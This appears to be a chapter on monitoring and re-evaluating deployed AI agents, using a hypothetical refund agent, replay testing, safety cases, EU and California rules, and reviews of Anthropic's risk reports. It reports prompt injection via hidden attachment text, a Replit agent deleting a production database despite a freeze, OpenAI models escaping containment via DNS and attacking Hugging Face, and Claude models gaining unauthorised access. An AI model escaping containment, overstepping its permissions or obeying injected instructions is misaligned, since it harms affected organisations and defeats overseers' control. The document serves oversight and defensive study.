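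A rollback makes sense if the shop's own change made the agent easier to trick. Suppose all four successful attacks came after an engineer installed a new attachment reader, and the same receipts fail against the old version in a test. Restoring the old version would be a quick, inexpensive fix. If the attacks succeeded because more fraudsters have discovered the shop, their receipts will probably work on the old version too.

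The shop also needs a saved version of the agent to roll back to. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, count rollback hooks and versioned logs among an agent's core components, and the shop would have to build both before it needed them. Restoring the agent still does not recover the money. Iyer describes the same problem between teams, where one team restores its model after another has already updated records and sent messages based on the faulty output, and nobody is responsible for correcting them. Lessons the agent has stored can also survive the rollback unless the shop restores its memory too, which would erase whatever customers have told the agent since that version was saved.

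A tighter guardrail is the better choice if the attacks share an action that legitimate claims rarely contain. Suppose that in 24 of the 30,000 episodes, including the four attacks, the agent paid an account whose number appeared only in an attachment. Having an employee review all 24 at $10 each would have cost $240 and prevented about $6,000 in losses. But a hidden instruction could get around this guardrail by telling the agent to change the account number in the customer's record first, so that a later refund would pass the check.

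If attackers keep finding new routes, the shop has reason to consider a redesign. The underlying weakness is that the model both reads untrusted text and chooses where the money goes. The agent could instead pass only an order number to the payment tool, which would look up the account that paid. Suppose this redesign costs $20,000 and ends both scenario B and the misdirected refunds of scenario A, which together cost $2,200 per 10,000 episodes. However, 118 legitimate refunds per 10,000 episodes also go to a different account, and employees would have to handle them at a cost of $1,180. The net saving would be $1,020 per 10,000 episodes, or every ten days, so the redesign would pay for itself in about 200 days.

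But if the shop has already installed the guardrail, and it prevents 90% of B's losses, the redesign can save only the remaining $850, which is less than the $1,180 for extra staff work. On expected loss alone, B's rise would justify installing the guardrail now, but it would justify the redesign only if attackers got around the guardrail.

### Replaying a change on old episodes

The shop can test a change by replay before making it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an operator can establish from a log and what evidence they have to add. It extends Kaplan and Garrick's triplets with a description of what the log records and which changes the operator may make. The procedure has five steps.

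1. Declare the change, the value of an episode that the new rule cuts short, and the conditions for approval.
2. Replay the old and new rules on each logged episode, up to the first point where they would act differently.
3. Read off the results that the log settles.
4. Resolve the remaining episodes by finding matching cases in the log, running new tests or calculating the best and worst possible results.
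5. Decide by comparing limits on harm and success with the conditions for approval, or name the evidence that is still missing.

In their toy example, a monitor gives an agent's four actions risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the present system lets all four run. A new guardrail would block any action scoring above 0.94, so replaying the log with that guardrail gets through the first two actions and stops at the third. The conclusions we can draw from the log depend on what happens when the guardrail blocks an action.

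| Case | What the new guardrail does | How to find the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | It never blocks anything in the episode | The logged result stands |
| Stopped | It blocks an action and ends the episode | Harm before the block still counts, and the operator declares the value of the unfinished task |
| Continuing | It refuses an action and lets the agent try something else | The log contains no such situation, so the operator needs new runs or has to work with a range |

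If the guardrail ends the toy episode, it would prevent harm from the fourth action but not from the second. These two cases look the same in a log that records only that the episode was harmful.

The refund agent's new guardrail agrees with the log in 29,976 of the 30,000 episodes. If it hands the other 24 to an employee, they are stopped cases, and the log is enough to evaluate them. If it tells the agent to try again, they are continuing cases, and the log doesn't show what the agent would do next. The agent might ask the customer for an account number, or it might carry out the hidden instruction by another route. Anywhere from none to all 24 could then end in fraud, so the shop could not tell whether the new guardrail would reduce fraud below the present four cases.

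Replay assumes invariance and no anticipation. Invariance means that everything outside the declared change stays the same, including the model, the tools and the users. This is doubtful for B because fraudsters whose attacks fail will try something else, so replay shows only how the guardrail would have handled last month's fraud. No anticipation means that the agent does not act differently because it knows about the new rule. Announcing a guardrail in the prompt can break this assumption, so it counts as a separate change from adding the guardrail. When Zhao and colleagues did this on purpose, aborted runs rose to 181 of 400, more than replay had predicted.

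### How well replay worked

Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on agents doing command-line tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment. They defined harm as an executed action that broke a stated policy. They recorded 7,200 episodes in which nothing was blocked, then considered two guardrails that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. A guardrail could be approved only if harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and the agent succeeded in at least 37%, with 95% confidence for each.

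| | Guardrail 1 | Guardrail 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which it would block something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate possible from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm rate estimated with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns and live | Reject | Approve |

The log alone decided neither case, because both ranges include 25%. Recording more episodes of the same kind would not have helped, since none would show what the agent does after a refusal. The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring action, so they could restart the blocked episodes from there and run only the remainder. The harm rate q then follows from a short formula:

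q = q₀ + mp

Here q₀ is the share of episodes confirmed as harmful from the log, m is the share whose outcome is still unknown, and p is the rate of harm among those unknown episodes. For guardrail 1, q₀ is 0.244 and m is 0.101. The published estimate implies that p was about 0.35, which gives 0.244 + 0.101 × 0.35 ≈ 0.279.

The reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs and needed half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. Zhao and colleagues calculated the size of that live test afterwards, and their comparison assumes that the log already exists. Counting every refusal as the end of the episode would have taken less computation but led to the wrong decision on guardrail 1. This method puts the guardrail's harm at 24.45%, which looks acceptable, but the live runs showed that it was not.

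Reruns can mislead if they don't accurately restore the state the agent was working from. In another experiment, a second agent took over a workspace from a first. The second agent's harm rate was 11.5% in live runs, about 11.8% in tests that started from the saved handover, and 17.8% in tests that started clean. The shop would similarly have to restore the customer's memory file, the order record and the conversation, not just resend the claim. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no number of reruns can reliably establish that a change is safe if errors in restoring the state could shift the overall harm rate by as much as the margin between the true rate and the permitted one.

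Missing details in the log also loosened the bound on the harm rate. For a guardrail that ends episodes, 300 logged episodes were enough to certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% if the log recorded when the harm occurred. Without those times, the lowest bound that could be certified was 15.9%. For a second log, the bounds were 5.1% and 11.1%. The refund agent's log should therefore include the time of every payment and edit as well as the final outcome of the claim.

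Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged episodes. The original model, given the same inputs and random seeds, reproduced all of them, but a new model reproduced none. A shop that replaces its model would therefore have to run its test claims from the beginning instead of relying on replay.

These tests all used models from one open-weight family, in a command-line sandbox or a simulated airline booking service, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight. Harm was also far more common in the tests than at the shop. If all 24 reruns of the shop's blocked claims ended safely, the harm rate among them could still be as high as about 12% by the rule of three, or three frauds in 30,000 episodes, which is barely better than the present four. Repeating each claim ten times would narrow the range, provided next month's attacks resembled last month's.

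### Testing and releasing the change

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The shop would run the new version on its core set of claims, on legitimate claims that the guardrail might block by mistake, and on every past incident. Similarly, when OpenAI brought back the long-running model whose internal use it had paused, it replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an unsuccessful attempt to log in to other employees' computing environments. A test like this shows whether known faults would recur, but is of little help in finding faults the designers haven't seen.

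Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, passing a test once means little. An agent that fails a test 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing once and only a 4% chance of passing 30 times in a row.

After the tests, the shop can release the new version in stages, for example to 10% of customers at first. It should assign each customer, rather than each episode, to a version, so that each customer's memory contains only that version's work. Running both versions at once also helps to identify causes, because a wave of fraud would affect both groups of customers, while a fault in the new version would affect only the customers assigned to it.

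Staged release reduces harm only during waits that last a fixed number of days, because the alarm needs the same number of episodes at any traffic level. Suppose the new version triples the rate of rule violations from 0.1% to 0.3%. The alarm needs about 4,500 of its episodes, which takes 4.5 days at full traffic or 45 days at a tenth of it. If complaints take ten days to arrive, judging them takes three and repair takes two, another 15,000 episodes pass at full traffic, but only 1,500 at a tenth. Staged release therefore cuts the total from 19,500 episodes to 6,000, and the number of extra violations from 39 to 12. But the shop needs 60 days to find and repair the fault instead of 20, which is a long time to hold back an improvement. The choice is easier for severe faults, because one that affected 5% of episodes would produce about five cases on the first day, even at a tenth of the traffic.

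A change that improves an indicator makes its old baseline too lenient. If the new version halves violations to 0.05%, a later return to 0.1% would double the rate without triggering an alarm based on the old figure. The shop should start a new baseline for each affected indicator, keep the old limits in force until the new baseline has enough data, and record the date, the version and the reason. Four weeks at the new rate would contain only about 14 violations, so the new baseline would be rough. A shop that changed the agent every two weeks would never complete a four-week baseline, which is a reason to group small changes into a monthly release. As with a frozen baseline, a person has to accept any rise before it becomes part of the new baseline.

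### Safety cases that change with the evidence

When a trigger fires, staff have to work out which of their earlier conclusions still hold. A safety case makes this easier. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A dynamic safety case also links the argument to measurements of the deployed system, so that new data can show when part of the argument no longer holds.

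In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose a framework for deriving safety indicators from a safety case and using the measurements to revise the risk assessment on which the case depends. They illustrate it with an aircraft that taxis autonomously. They also outline a formal notion of consistency between the indicators and the safety case, as a basis for building the framework into their software tool, AdvoCATE.

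For the refund agent, the main claim might be that hidden instructions will cost less than $2,000 per 10,000 episodes. The invented argument below supports this claim.

| Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|
| At most 10 malicious attachments arrive per 10,000 episodes | Attachments with invisible text |
| At most 10% of them succeed | Resulting payments to accounts named only in the attachment |
| A successful attack costs $1,500 on average | Amounts in frauds that the bank confirms |

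Multiplying the three gives an expected loss of $1,500, so the claim holds. If 20 malicious attachments arrive instead, the expected loss rises to $3,000 and the claim fails, even though the agent resists attacks as well as before. The shop then has to reduce the risk or withdraw the claim. The response depends on which assumption failed. A rollback probably won't help if more attachments are arriving, but recent changes to the agent are worth checking if a larger share of attacks succeeds.

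The method depends on people writing down the right assumptions. For example, an attack through visible text would not register on the attachment indicator, so the safety case would look sound while losses grew. Denney and Pai's paper is a proposal from aviation and does not show that dynamic safety cases prevent harm from AI agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

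### Two redesigns after incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent run by the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite an explicit code freeze. Iyer includes the incident among documented failures. A production database holds the data that a working service depends on, while a development database is for trying things out. Zhao and colleagues point out that Replit separated the two only after the deletion.

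The separation was a redesign because it changed what the agent could reach while working on new code, whereas the freeze had depended on the agent's compliance. The refund agent could not use quite the same solution for scenario C, since its job includes editing live orders. Instead, it could place each edit in a queue, where a simple program would accept changes to an order's status but reject deletions.

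The other case involved a research model at OpenAI, not an agent used by customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. On 20 September, a model being tested on a search task escaped. It had access to a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

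TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further with simulated attacks. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved.

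According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, training restarted on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop model output if it goes down. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to detect and judge a problem, so in a repeat of the September incident most of the delay would come before the decision.

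Not all of this would work for a customer-facing agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists containment in sandboxes under research, and monitoring and protection against misuse under its two stages of deployment. A refund agent needs a connection to customers and the bank to be useful. But the shop could adopt a stop mechanism that works even when other parts fail, and test it regularly.

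### Automatic or human decisions

The September incident can support either side of the argument about automation. The automatic shutdown failed and a person had to end the run, but a person had also known about the alert for two and a half hours. An operator should therefore have both an automatic shutdown and a person who can end the run, and neither should depend on the other.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure from August that leaves the decision to pause with people but makes pausing the default when they are in doubt. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing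 cost of the model runs it covers.

How much the shop should automate depends on what the automatic response costs. Suppose an alarm concerns payments to unfamiliar accounts, and 70% of such alarms are real. A real fault costs $300 a day, and employees need three days to investigate. Acting immediately would save $630 on average. Stopping the agent completely would leave 3,000 claims for staff to handle, at a cost of $30,000. Requiring approval only for refunds to an account other than the one that paid would affect about 36 claims and cost $360. The shop should therefore automate the approval requirement and have a person decide whether to stop the agent completely. If the agent began deleting records, the benefit of automatically blocking edits would far outweigh the inconvenience.

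Automatic responses give attackers a new target. A fraudster or competitor could send doctored receipts just to trigger the restriction and slow down every customer who has changed banks. An automatic rollback might also restore a version with a weakness that the shop has since repaired.

Software can also reliably start a re-evaluation by opening a case and naming the scenarios whose assumptions have failed. It is much less suited to deciding the outcome. The counts alone may not show whether B rose because of a new attachment reader or a new gang of fraudsters. A manager should decide whether 118 honest customers should wait longer so that two others get their money, because that depends on what the shop owes its customers. The restriction should stay in place until the manager decides.

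## What laws require and what developers do

The shop chose all of its own indicators, triggers and review dates. The European Union's AI Act, a European code of practice for model developers and California's SB 53 impose some of these. The three differ in whom they cover, what forces a company to revise its risk assessment, how quickly it must act and who sees the result.

| | AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Code of practice | SB 53 |
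|---|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor or report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Large developers of frontier models |
| What forces a revision | Data from real use that reveal new risks | Reason to think the case for accepting a risk has materially weakened | A yearly review of the company's framework, or a new or substantially modified model |
| How soon | No fixed interval for reviews; serious incidents within 15 days, some sooner | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Framework changes published within 30 days; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
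| Who sees the result | Regulators | The EU's AI Office | The public sees the framework and model reports; a state office receives incident reports |

None of them would normally require the shop to monitor its refund agent. The code and SB 53 cover companies that develop the most powerful models, and the monitoring duty in the AI Act depends on what a system is for.

### The AI Act

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A shop that builds an agent for itself is therefore a provider, but Article 72 only requires providers to monitor high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as employment, education and access to essential services. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under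 the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that pays refunds does not fall under a listed use, though it would if the shop also had it rank job applicants.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate any risks that the data reveal. Together, these duties form a cycle of monitoring and re-evaluation, although the Act does not specify any indicators, thresholds or intervals for it.

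The start date of these duties is less clear. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed the core rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, treats both articles as having applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products.

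The monitoring duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, and Article 9. The amended Article 111 also exempts most systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

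That exemption is harder to apply to an agent than to a lift. Suppose a recruitment agent already in use learns from its memory to favour applicants from one university. Its behaviour has changed, but its provider could argue that its design has not. A regulator might disagree because the design includes a memory that can change behaviour. The amendments don't settle the question.

The Omnibus also dropped a planned binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed rules apply. The stated aim is to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. This is sensible, but the change leaves providers to choose their own thresholds, which participants in the NIST workshops had found difficult.

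Article 73 sets firmer deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to health or property, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause, so an operator planning a rollback should first save a copy of the faulty version. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission consulted on draft reporting guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version by the summer of 2026.

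### The code of practice and SB 53

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to the cycle described here. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The version published in July 2025 requires signatories to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that the justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. Examples include new tools, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the developer must finish updating the report before putting the new version on the market.

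These triggers cover changes by the operator, changes in use and tests that have gone out of date. The six-monthly update adds a calendar trigger. However, the signatory decides whether its justification has been "materially undermined", and the code sets no numerical threshold. A developer and the AI Office could therefore disagree about whether the same rise in incidents required an update.

The main duties in California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must review the framework at least once a year and give reasons for any material change. The framework must describe what would trigger an update,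 but developers choose the triggers. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Incident reporting deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, which weakens them. If a fault begins on 1 March and the company discovers it on 1 June, a report due within 15 days can arrive as late as 16 June, 107 days after the fault began. If better monitoring found the fault in ten days, the report would be due by day 25. A company that never finds the fault can't miss the deadline, so a reporting rule without a separate duty to monitor gives companies some incentive not to look for faults.

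Even a company that is looking for incidents can take months to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic announced three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts that should have been included, and these contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

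### Developers' own frameworks

Both the code and SB 53 rely heavily on frameworks that developers write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and did not define a process for finding new ones. An organisation that follows such a framework could still miss scenario drift.

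Under the criteria, a company should set thresholds in pairs, so that when a risk indicator passes a certain level, its safeguards must reach a stated strength. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment. The shop might decide, for example, that if more than 20 malicious attachments arrive per 10,000 claims, its guardrail must stop at least 90% of them, or the agent will no longer read attachments. To set such numbers, a company has to know its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

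The scores reflect written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. Judging the text is also partly subjective, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by one of the paper's co-authors. But the standard is at least partly achievable, since a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 both set capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical needed them during development as well. OpenAI could add a newly found risk to the tracked categories if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Google DeepMind's September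 2025 framework defined critical capability levels and used early-warning tests to detect when a model was approaching one.

A capability threshold is a good trigger when a new model arrives but a poor one when people start using a model differently. ChatGPT's sycophancy, for example, became more dangerous without any new capability. OpenAI's default of pausing after certain alarms is closer to a behaviour-based trigger.

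Anthropic has since changed its approach, and version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy relies on periodic risk reports. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the new version for abandoning earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both the policy and the framework as necessary for flexibility.

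Developers have good reason to keep thresholds flexible, because one set two years ago may concern the wrong danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a weakened commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and recommended change logs. SB 53's requirement that companies explain material changes should help. However, the law also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

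### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report rates each of four kinds of threat, much like a scenario list. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights changes since the first report in February. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also revised its past rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had reached the top of the scale on the best tests.

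Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment rating for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples missing from the public version.

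A reader can reasonably accept a conclusion and reject much of the evidence for it. The shop was in a similar position after 30 days without a deletion. A reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous system would probably have produced a different one. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods rate the risk "low" 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the reader's estimate only to about 14%.

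METR's reason for agreeing may not hold for later models. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor may not be safe, even with the same safeguards. A new model should therefore get a fresh assessment, regardless of when the next report is due.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply.

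METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risk from automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was low, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a possibility that readers learned of 113 days after that date.

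### Periodic reports and continuous oversight

Delays like this are behind a broader criticism of the law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on three unstated assumptions: a system has clear limits when it goes into use, its risks then stay fairly stable, and each company's responsibility is easy to identify. All three are less likely to hold for an agent that plans, adapts and uses outside tools. They conclude that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or to intervene when necessary.

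One of their examples resembles the shop. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in a second trial there, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. A regulator who had read only a report on the second office trial would have had little warning of these losses.

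New risks can also take months to appear in periodic reports. Anthropic's August report covered February to July and appeared on 14 August. If the next report follows the same schedule, a risk that emerges on 1 August will first be reported about six and a half months later, unless the company discloses it earlier. Outside assessments can also cover only a short period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered a single month.

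A regulator could instead receive a continuous stream of data, but reviewing it would take a lot of work. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. A regulator could not read even the flagged transcripts by hand, so it would also need an AI reviewer, and researchers are still working on reliable ways for outsiders to check AI-run oversight.

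False alarms would grow with the amount of data. If 1,000 shops each passed on ten false flags a day, as the refund agent's imperfect monitor would, a regulator would have to deal with 10,000 a day.

Privacy is a further objection, because the shop's logs contain complaints, purchases and account numbers. A regulator that held live copies from many companies would attract thieves. The shop could instead send counts, such as the daily number of payments to unfamiliar accounts, which would reveal much less about individuals. But the counts would cover only the scenarios on the shop's list, so the regulator would miss the same risks as the shop.

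Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. This could reduce the delay, because evaluators inside the company don't have to wait for the next report.

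Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public cannot check it. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White replied for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the omitted material could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called them a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

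Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish such evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy. The July amendments let the EU's AI Office order a company to give access to its AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data. The office can also appoint independent experts. It can inspect at any time, which answers part of Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism, but someone still has to notice a reason to inspect.

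The AI Office's new powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms. A national authority would normally oversee an agent that a shop builds on another company's model. When the Future of Privacy Forum described the amendments, only a few EU countries had told the Commission their contact point for such matters.

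A workable compromise might leave the full logs with the company, protected against deletion, while the regulator receives incident reports and a few agreed counts. Inspectors could open the transcripts when a count changed, and also at random, since the counts would miss some harms. This would cost far less than giving the regulator a live copy of everything, and would reveal less about customers. It would still need a rule about changes that suppliers make. For high-risk systems, the amended Article 25 will require a written agreement on the information and technical access that a supplier must provide. The shop falls outside that rule, but it could ask its model supplier for a similar clause guaranteeing notice before each update.
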